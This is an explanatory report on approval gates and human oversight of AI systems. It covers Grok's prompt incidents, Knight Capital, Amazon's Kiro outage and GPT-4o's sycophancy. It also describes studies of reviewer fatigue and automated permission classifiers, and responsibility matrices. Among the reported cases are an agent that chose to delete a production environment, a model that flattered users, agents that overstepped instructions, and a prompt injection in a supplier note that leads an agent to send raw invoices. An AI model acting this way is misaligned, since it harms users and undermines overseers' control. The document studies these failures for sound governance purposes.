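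Koch has published the rules as open-source code, with tests showing that software can apply them to prepared cases. The more advanced checks are not yet part of the software that runs the agents, and there is no evidence from production use. Koch proposes to compare the full set of rules with simpler ones, such as accepting any signed evidence, on cases that include expired approvals and files that change after approval. A later field study would measure how many defects get through, how long the work takes and how much effort reviewers spend.

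## Why have approval gates failed in practice?

Koch's rules have not yet been tried in a production system, but companies have run simpler approval gates for years, and some of the failures are public. In some cases, a person skipped the gate. In others, there was no gate where the mistake got in, or the approvers reviewed the evidence, agreed to the release and turned out to be wrong. A technical gate can prevent a skipped or missing review, but it does little when the approvers judge badly.

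The evidence for these cases is uneven. A regulator investigated the oldest, while information about the others comes mainly from company statements and from what employees told reporters. The cases also can't show how often gates fail, because a gate that stops a bad change rarely makes the news.

### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI reverted the change after users pointed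 it out. Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should" and was glad that the company kept its prompts open.

Open prompts helped users find the line, but only after it had gone live. Babuschkin's explanation also suggests that the review was a process gate, which worked as long as every employee knew to ask first and did so.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player and one about a picture of a dog, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes. xAI responded the next day with a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. It called the change unauthorised and said that someone had "circumvented" the existing review process for prompt changes.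 xAI promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- Additional checks would ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did not name the person or explain how the change got past the review. Grok itself posted that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's reply is no evidence of what happened inside the company. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the employee ignored an instruction or used an exception that the software allowed. If it was an instruction, a server that loads only prompts with a second person's approval would have stopped the change. If it was an exception, xAI also needed a rule that nobody can grant one alone.

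xAI did publish its prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed those for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the account on X among the contents of the GitHub repository. There is less evidence of the promised checks. In its risk framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) counts system prompts among its safeguards and says that it designates "risk owners", but does not describe who must approve a change to a prompt. The framework that replaced it, xAI (2026), mentions insider threats and limits on each employee's access. Such limits may well restrict who can edit a prompt, but this framework doesn't describe a review rule either. xAI may have built the checks without describing them.

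An incident in July 2025 partly tested the new arrangements. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI published a new instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a code update that went live on 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. The company said the update had unexpectedly brought discarded instructions back into use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the account.

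By xAI's account, nobody edited the prompt without review in July, and the old instructions came in with a change to other software. The company may therefore have literally kept its promise. A gate would have had to check the complete text after the software assembled it and before the model received it. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that a sentence xAI blamed for the posts appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. If the monitoring team was already at work, its 16-hour response was slow.

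Even an accurate public copy would cover only part of what shapes Grok's answers. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. When someone asked for more openness about other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The public copy may also have fallen out of date. In late May 2026, the *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks code repositories, showed the last update as six months old. If that is right, xAI had either left those prompts unchanged for half a year or stopped publishing the changes.

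Grok's next scandal involved its image tool, so it did not test the review of prompts. Over one 24-hour period in January 2026, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI first blamed users and later announced technical restrictions. It did not blame an unauthorised change this time, which leaves open who had approved the image tool and on what evidence.

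### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading because a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The system involved no AI, but the case is unusually well documented. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what happened.

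The servers ran a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. Knight had added code for a new type of order and reused an old switch to turn it on. Years earlier, that switch had activated a function called Power Peg, and on the eighth server, which still had the old code, it did so again. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, but the counter no longer worked there, so the server kept buying and selling.

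| Date | What happened | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers | A safeguard against starting it by accident |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter to another part of the program | A new test of Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one of the eight servers | A review by a second technician |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | Before trading opened, 97 automatic e-mails reported the error "Power Peg disabled" | An alert that somebody had to read |
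| 1 August, 9:30 a.m. | The market opened and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping | An automatic limit on outgoing orders |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then made the same error | Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

By the end, 212 customer orders had led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. A program that compared the hash of the code on all eight servers would have been more reliable, because a second technician can also overlook a server.

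Knight's unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff were supposed to watch a monitoring screen, which did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. In effect, Knight relied on a process gate when only a technical gate could have acted fast enough.

The attempted repair made things worse because it brought back the old version, which was the dangerous one. The lender from the earlier sections plans to go back to prompt 11 in an emergency, which is safe only if prompt 11 still works with the parts of the system that have changed since. Its original approval doesn't show that it does, because the approver had not seen those changes. The lender should test its fallback whenever it changes another part of the system.

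Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send out erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

Senior approval did not make up for the missing check. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certification of its risk controls, after eight senior employees had signed their own. His certification stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. He didn't notice the error. According to SEC (2013), Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

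### Amazon's Kiro outage and the disputed sign-off rule

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after engineers let an AI agent work on it. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, and Amazon publicly disputed the report. GeekWire describes both accounts.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

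Amazon blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a role (a set of access rights) had the wrong settings, which could have happened with any tool or with manual work. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon still added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the systems customers use).

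The two sides also disagreed about whether there had been a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The main accounts of the December outage are compatible, since Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and the faulty role may have allowed it to. By the NESS test from the first section, the choice and the role would then both be causes. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that one would have. In Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said that human operators act with an understanding of the overall environment, whereas an AI uses whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal.

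Amazon's remedy suggests that peer review had not previously been mandatory for this kind of access. Whether it would have prevented the outage depends on whether the reviewer approves each destructive change or only who gets access. Narrower credentials for the agent would have stopped the deletion without a reviewer.

A second dispute, about Amazon's online shop, followed in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises another Financial Times report. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". An internal briefing mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted code change. According to Tech Brew, CNBC found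 that someone had removed the point about generative AI from the document before the meeting.

Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The e-mail and the briefing show that managers were worried about AI-assisted changes, but they don't confirm that the sign-off rule existed.

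If Amazon's description of the incident is right, the reported rule might have missed it. An engineer who reads bad advice and then makes the change herself may not think of it as AI-assisted, which is another reason not to tie the number of approvers to an AI label. A second reviewer could also have trusted the same wiki. Updating or removing the page would have fixed the error at its source. Tech Brew notes that companies can already generate more code than they can easily review. Sending all of it to a few senior engineers could leave them too little time to read it properly.

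### OpenAI's decision to release a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had gone through several kinds of review. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI explained its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

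OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the model's flattery.

OpenAI checked the model in four ways before the launch. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

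OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

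A technical gate would have let this update through, because the required tests had good results and the company had decided to launch. Part of the failure was that OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published principles for its models discourage flattery. A technical gate that required such a test could have blocked the update. But software can only require tests that somebody has thought of, and the next harmful trait may be one that nobody has measured.

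The user trial gave less independent evidence than it seemed to. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included such ratings among its measures in user trials. A model that learns to please people will do well in both training and trials. The lender would make the same mistake if it trained its model on loan officers' past decisions and then tested whether the model agreed with loan officers. The expert testers used a different standard, so their unease deserved more weight than their numbers alone would justify.

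OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to formally consider a model's behaviour before each launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on people's impressions, even when the measured results look good. This goes further than Knight's response to its 2011 loss, because it could also catch faults OpenAI has not yet thought of. OpenAI has reported some follow-up to the Future of Life Institute, saying that since GPT-5.3 it has tested how models handle mental health before deploying them.

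If testers often have vague doubts about new versions, a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. OpenAI has not reported how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot estimate how many good releases such a rule would delay. A milder rule would be to hold the release until a named person has answered the testers' objection in writing. Software could enforce the hold but not judge the quality of the answer. For a routine change to a chatbot's personality, a few days' delay would have done little harm.

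OpenAI was frank about the decision but did not say who made it. It wrote "we decided to launch the model", so readers can't tell whether the person with the final say had read the testers' comments or only a summary of the results.

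## Does a recorded approval show that a person made the decision?

Even if OpenAI had named the person who approved the flattering update, readers would not know how closely that person had looked at it. Similarly, the lender's log records that the case reviewer pressed "confirm" on the electrician's refusal, but not what she read first or whether she would have noticed a wrong refusal. Researchers have begun to measure how often reviewers notice mistakes, mostly by studying people who approve the actions of AI agents, and the reviewers have done poorly.

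### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans, so an automated check now decides whether to allow most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this check with human reviewers.

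A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

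Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. This decline fits what NIST calls consent fatigue, also known as approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only some of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without looking for reasons against it, may explain some of the rest.

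The study's conditions may also have contributed. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may not have known which commands were normal there. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably look harder. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the check blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

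Data from real use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of prompts for single actions, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, though, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. At some point, 62% of users have switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

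*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar weakness among people who had little time to get tired. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action separately still let through about 40% of those seven.

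### Would a second reviewer help?

If each reviewer catches a share *p* of dangerous commands, and reviewers err independently, *n* reviewers together catch 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 13.6%, two reviewers catch about 25%, and matching the automated check's 89% takes 16. At the 5% rate that testers reached late in a session, it would take more than 40.

Even these numbers overstate the benefit of extra reviewers, because reviewers rarely err independently. They see the same screen, have approved the same kind of harmless request many times before, and may each assume that the other is reading carefully. Suppose that a fifth of dangerous commands look dangerous and a reviewer catches 68% of those, while the rest look so ordinary that nobody catches them. A single reviewer still catches 13.6% overall, but extra reviewers add very little.

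| Reviewers | Caught if errors are independent | Caught if four-fifths of the commands fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | 52% | 20% |
| 16 | 90% | 20% |

The testers and the automated check in the experiment may have shared some blind spots. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked only six of them. They would have blocked about 16 if people and software had erred independently. Adding a human to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. Two people with the same training and the same screen probably share even more blind spots than a person and a classifier. Two-person approval still prevents one employee from acting alone, but it is a weak way to catch mistakes that both people are likely to overlook.

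### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Like software developers, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna have approved decisions in bulk. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx system, which flags a claim when the test or treatment is not on the list Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

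One patient, a physician, received a letter from Cigna refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test as "not medically necessary". A medical director had signed it. ProPublica found that this director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, and only an outside reviewer overturned it, seven months after the test. Anyone tracing the refusal would have found the director's name at once but learned almost nothing about who had made the decision.

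Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so when they used PxDx. In March 2025, the judge rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He also considered a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He noted that,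 at 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients lost their remaining claims because Cigna showed that PxDx never processed their cases.

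In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the applicable coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides ask for until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

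Cigna's defence is partly persuasive. If a mismatch between two codes settles whether the plan covers a test, a doctor would add little by reading each file. The decision that matters is then which tests go on the list. ProPublica reports that in 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test, estimated that doing so would turn down more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and then added it. Whoever approved that change had far more influence on the outcome of those claims than the doctors who later signed the letters.

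### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer can only catch what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the software approved actions automatically, in some cases because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user might have to approve "python3 setup.py", which sounds routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

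Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much people's approval decisions improve when they have better information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. Each of the eighty volunteers used one of four approval prompts and made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

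| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

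Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of arranging it better is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. The best prompt also took twice as long as the simplest one. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and would still approve roughly one unsafe request in four. The volunteers made only twelve decisions, so the study cannot show whether they would keep reading the longer prompts after a month.

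The source of the information matters too. In many agents, the model that wants to run a command also writes the explanation the user reads. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation, and recommends that the surrounding software show its own warning before the agent's explanation. The lender made this mistake with the electrician, because the reviewer read only the one-line reason that the system had produced. She could instead read the tax returns and the income policy and write down her own decision before seeing the system's. This takes about as long as deciding without AI, so the lender might reserve it for refusals, or for a random sample of them.

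### Fewer and larger decisions

People reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests asking them to approve plans. Some agents already do this, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A person then reads one substantial plan instead of fifty trivial actions. However, a plan to "remove duplicate applications" lacks the exact list that Koch's rules require, so the deletion may need separate approval.

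Fewer prompts do not automatically make people more careful. One group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the share of overreaching actions the group let through was 20 percentage points higher than among people who decided on every action separately. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so participants still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked.

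The choice of which prompts to keep therefore matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates payment agents with reviewers who become more likely to approve after each prompt. When the software asked only about amounts and new payees, there were 0.31 successful attacks per session, and actions that no longer triggered a prompt accounted for 0.25 of the 0.31. The reviewers' fatigue is assumed rather than measured, but harmful actions could also go unreviewed at the lender if it required approval for every reopened application but not for deletions.

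Software that learns from past approvals may also mistake fatigue for a preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference for this reason. If the complaints manager has clicked "allow" on forty deletions in a row, she may only be tired, but an agent could conclude that she no longer wants to be asked.

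### Measuring the review

The most direct test of whether a reviewer catches errors is to plant some. The lender could put refusals it knows are wrong into the case reviewer's queue, count how many she overturns, and remove all the planted cases before any letter goes out. Anthropic's experiment used the same method. The lender should also count how many correct refusals she overturns, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error. Hossain and colleagues report both rates for this reason.

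Small tests can mislead, because a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The planted cases also have to resemble the errors the system makes. If they all contain an obvious slip, such as a missing signature, the test doesn't show whether the reviewer would catch a mistake about an irregular income. Reviewers should know that the lender plants cases, both out of fairness and because expecting them may keep reviewers alert.

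The lender can also record the conditions of each review. On a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a reviewer saw, which model version made the recommendation and whether it was still possible to intervene. A reply by Royce Priem adds that nobody can reconstruct some of these facts afterwards, so the software has to capture them at the time. For the electrician, the record might read:

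```
Application:      no. 4471, 17 June
Shown:            refusal and one-line reason (hash 77b1)
Available:        tax returns, income policy; neither opened
On screen:        4 seconds
Could intervene:  yes, letter not yet sent
Decision:         confirmed
Signature:        the case reviewer's key
```

Her four seconds on the page and the two unopened documents are strong evidence that she did not check the electrician's income. Five minutes would be much weaker evidence that she did, since she could have left the page open while she was at lunch. Viewing times are therefore better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. The record also shows whether the lender gave her a fair chance to review each case. If she has to confirm 900 refusals in an hour, whoever set that number is mainly at fault, although she may well be blamed.

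In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give a false sense of security. He proposes that before an agency relies on human oversight, it should justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

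Whether a weak reviewer is better than none depends on whether the organisation would have deployed the system without one. The testers did stop 143 dangerous commands, but Green worries that the promise of a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable in the first place. At the lender, the deployment approver might never have extended the system to all online customers if she had known that the reviewer would catch only one wrong refusal in seven.

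### Who is the approver when a classifier permits the action?

If people review routine actions so badly, software could review them instead and leave people the few decisions that deserve attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that does this. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without approval. A classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block actions, judges most others. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

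An early version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. The classifier was therefore least reliable at judging whether a person had permitted the action, which is what matters most for a trace.

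Later results look better but have limitations. Anthropic found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In Yan's study, a different design with automated review let through about six percentage points more overreaching actions than separate human approvals, a gap well within the margin of error. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the automated check is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

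Now suppose that a classifier, not the complaints manager, had permitted the agent to delete the twelve applications. The classifier cannot be the approver, because it only applies a permission that somebody else gave. There are several candidates:

- **The user** wrote the instruction and may have chosen auto mode, or may simply never have changed the default.
- **The company's administrator** can set the mode for all staff, add rules about what the agent may never do, or switch auto mode off.
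- **The vendor** wrote the classifier's fixed instructions, decided how cautious it should be, and chose the default.

A log that says "approved" for this deletion hides all of this. The lender should record something like:

```
Action:          delete 12 applications
Allowed by:      classifier, version 3, rule set 8
Mode:            auto, set for all staff by the administrator
Instruction:     "please fix the wrong refusals from June"
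Human approval:  none for this action
```

The investigator can then ask the administrator why deletions were left to a classifier and what the administrator knew about its error rate. She doesn't need to ask whether the manager looked at the electrician's file, since nobody asked the manager to. If the lender's agents attempted 50 such oversteps a year and the classifier missed 17%, eight or nine would go through. Whoever switches auto mode on for the whole company accepts roughly that many errors, just as whoever added the nerve test to Cigna's list accepted thousands of denials. The administrator can reduce the damage by taking away the agent's right to delete or by sending every deletion to a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

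A personal plan has no administrator. If the user never touched the setting, the only people we can show chose to let a classifier decide are the vendor's employees. The user may have seen a notice about the new default, but dismissing a notice is even weaker evidence of a decision than approving something without reading it.

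## How is responsibility divided across data, model and deployment?

If two approvers each check half of a change, or a vendor's default determines something no customer thought about, it is hard to work out afterwards who should have decided. Many organisations try to settle this in advance with a responsibility matrix, a table with a row for each task and a column for each role. The most common version is RACI, named after the four letters in its cells. A role marked R (responsible) does the work. The role marked A (accountable) has the final say and answers for the result. Roles marked C (consulted) give an opinion beforehand, and those marked I (informed) hear about the decision afterwards.

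"Responsible" here means doing the work, which is narrower than its meaning in law or ethics. An engineer who trains a model is responsible for the training, even if somebody else would take the blame for a bad result. Several roles can share the work, but each task should have exactly one accountable role. Otherwise the task may never get done, either because no role is accountable for it or because two are and each leaves it to the other.

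### The lender's matrix

The lender's matrix might have looked like this in June, when its system refused the electrician. The supplier is the developer that sold the lender its base model.

| Task | Engineers | Data approver | Model approver | Configuration approver | Deployment approver | Head of compliance | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: choose files for training | R | A | C | – | – | C | – |
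| Training: adapt the base model | R | I | A | – | – | – | C |
| Evaluation: test the model with the current prompt | R | – | C | C | I | – | C |
| Release: permit the trained model | R | I | A | I | I | C | – |
| Configuration: change the prompt or settings | R | – | I | A | I | C | – |
| Deployment: extend the system to more users | R | – | C | C | A | C | – |
| Monitoring: watch for errors and model changes | R | – | I | I | A | I | R |
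| Incident response: stop, correct and restart | R | – | C | C | A | A | C |

The evaluation row has no A because the model approver had released M7 before prompt 12 existed, and the configuration approver was accountable only for the prompt. The lender could make the model approver accountable for this row, since she knows the tests and has no stake in the new prompt. The deployment approver also sees both the model and the prompt, but she wants to launch the system and might accept too little testing.

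The incident row lists two accountable people. The deployment approver can stop the system because she put it into service, and the head of compliance can stop it because wrong refusals may break the law. When the electrician complains, each may wait for the other to act. The row contains two tasks, so the lender can make the head of compliance accountable for stopping the system and the deployment approver accountable for restarting it. Engineers can still have permission to stop the system at night, as long as one person is accountable for whether someone stops it in time.

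The matrix shows the gap in evaluation only because the lender included the current prompt in the task description. If the lender had called the task "test the model before release", the model approver would have been accountable for it and the matrix would have looked complete.

### What the general frameworks leave open

The best-known AI frameworks require organisations to assign roles but mostly let them decide who is responsible for what. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has four functions called govern, map, measure and manage (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*). Under "govern", it asks organisations to document roles and lines of communication, and it expects executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. It requires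 top management to assign roles, and one of its controls covers how a company divides responsibilities with its suppliers, partners and customers. A lender could document its roles thoroughly under either framework and still not notice that nobody is responsible for testing the model with a new prompt.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is more specific. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, IMDA, launched it in January 2026, and compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA illustrates how a company might divide the work among four groups:

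- Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on the data that agents may reach.
- Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agents.
- Cybersecurity teams set the basic protections and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses.
- Users follow the rules, attend training and report problems.

In this illustration, the product team tests its own work. The *Quality management system guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, is more cautious and recommends that the team testing a system be separate from the teams that design and develop it, whatever the size of the company. At the lender, the engineers who trained M7 also tested it, so the only independent judgement came from the model approver, who worked from their results.

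IMDA also describes how individual companies have divided the work. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. The "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people supervise the tool. A technology risk team advises on controls, and users check each draft before relying on it. PwC has the developers look out for changes to the underlying model so that users don't have to notice them themselves.

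The drug company MSD grades agents in five levels by their freedom to act and requires more approval at higher levels. Agents at the lowest levels go through a quick procedure, while those higher up need an impact assessment or a review by the company's system architects. MSD is building software to enforce its rules while agents run, and it will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place. It thus treats a process gate as enough for a harmless agent but also requires a technical gate for a powerful one.

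### Bank guidance that excludes language models

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and in April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their model guidance from 2011. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends that banks specify the individuals responsible for key activities from development to monitoring. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning that experts critically examine a model, with enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

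By this standard, the lender's evaluation row should have an accountable person who can delay a launch. However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". For these systems, a bank's ordinary governance should decide which controls are appropriate. The guidance therefore doesn't cover the lender's language model, though it would cover a conventional credit score used for the same purpose. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what the regulators withdrew at the same time, including 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models.

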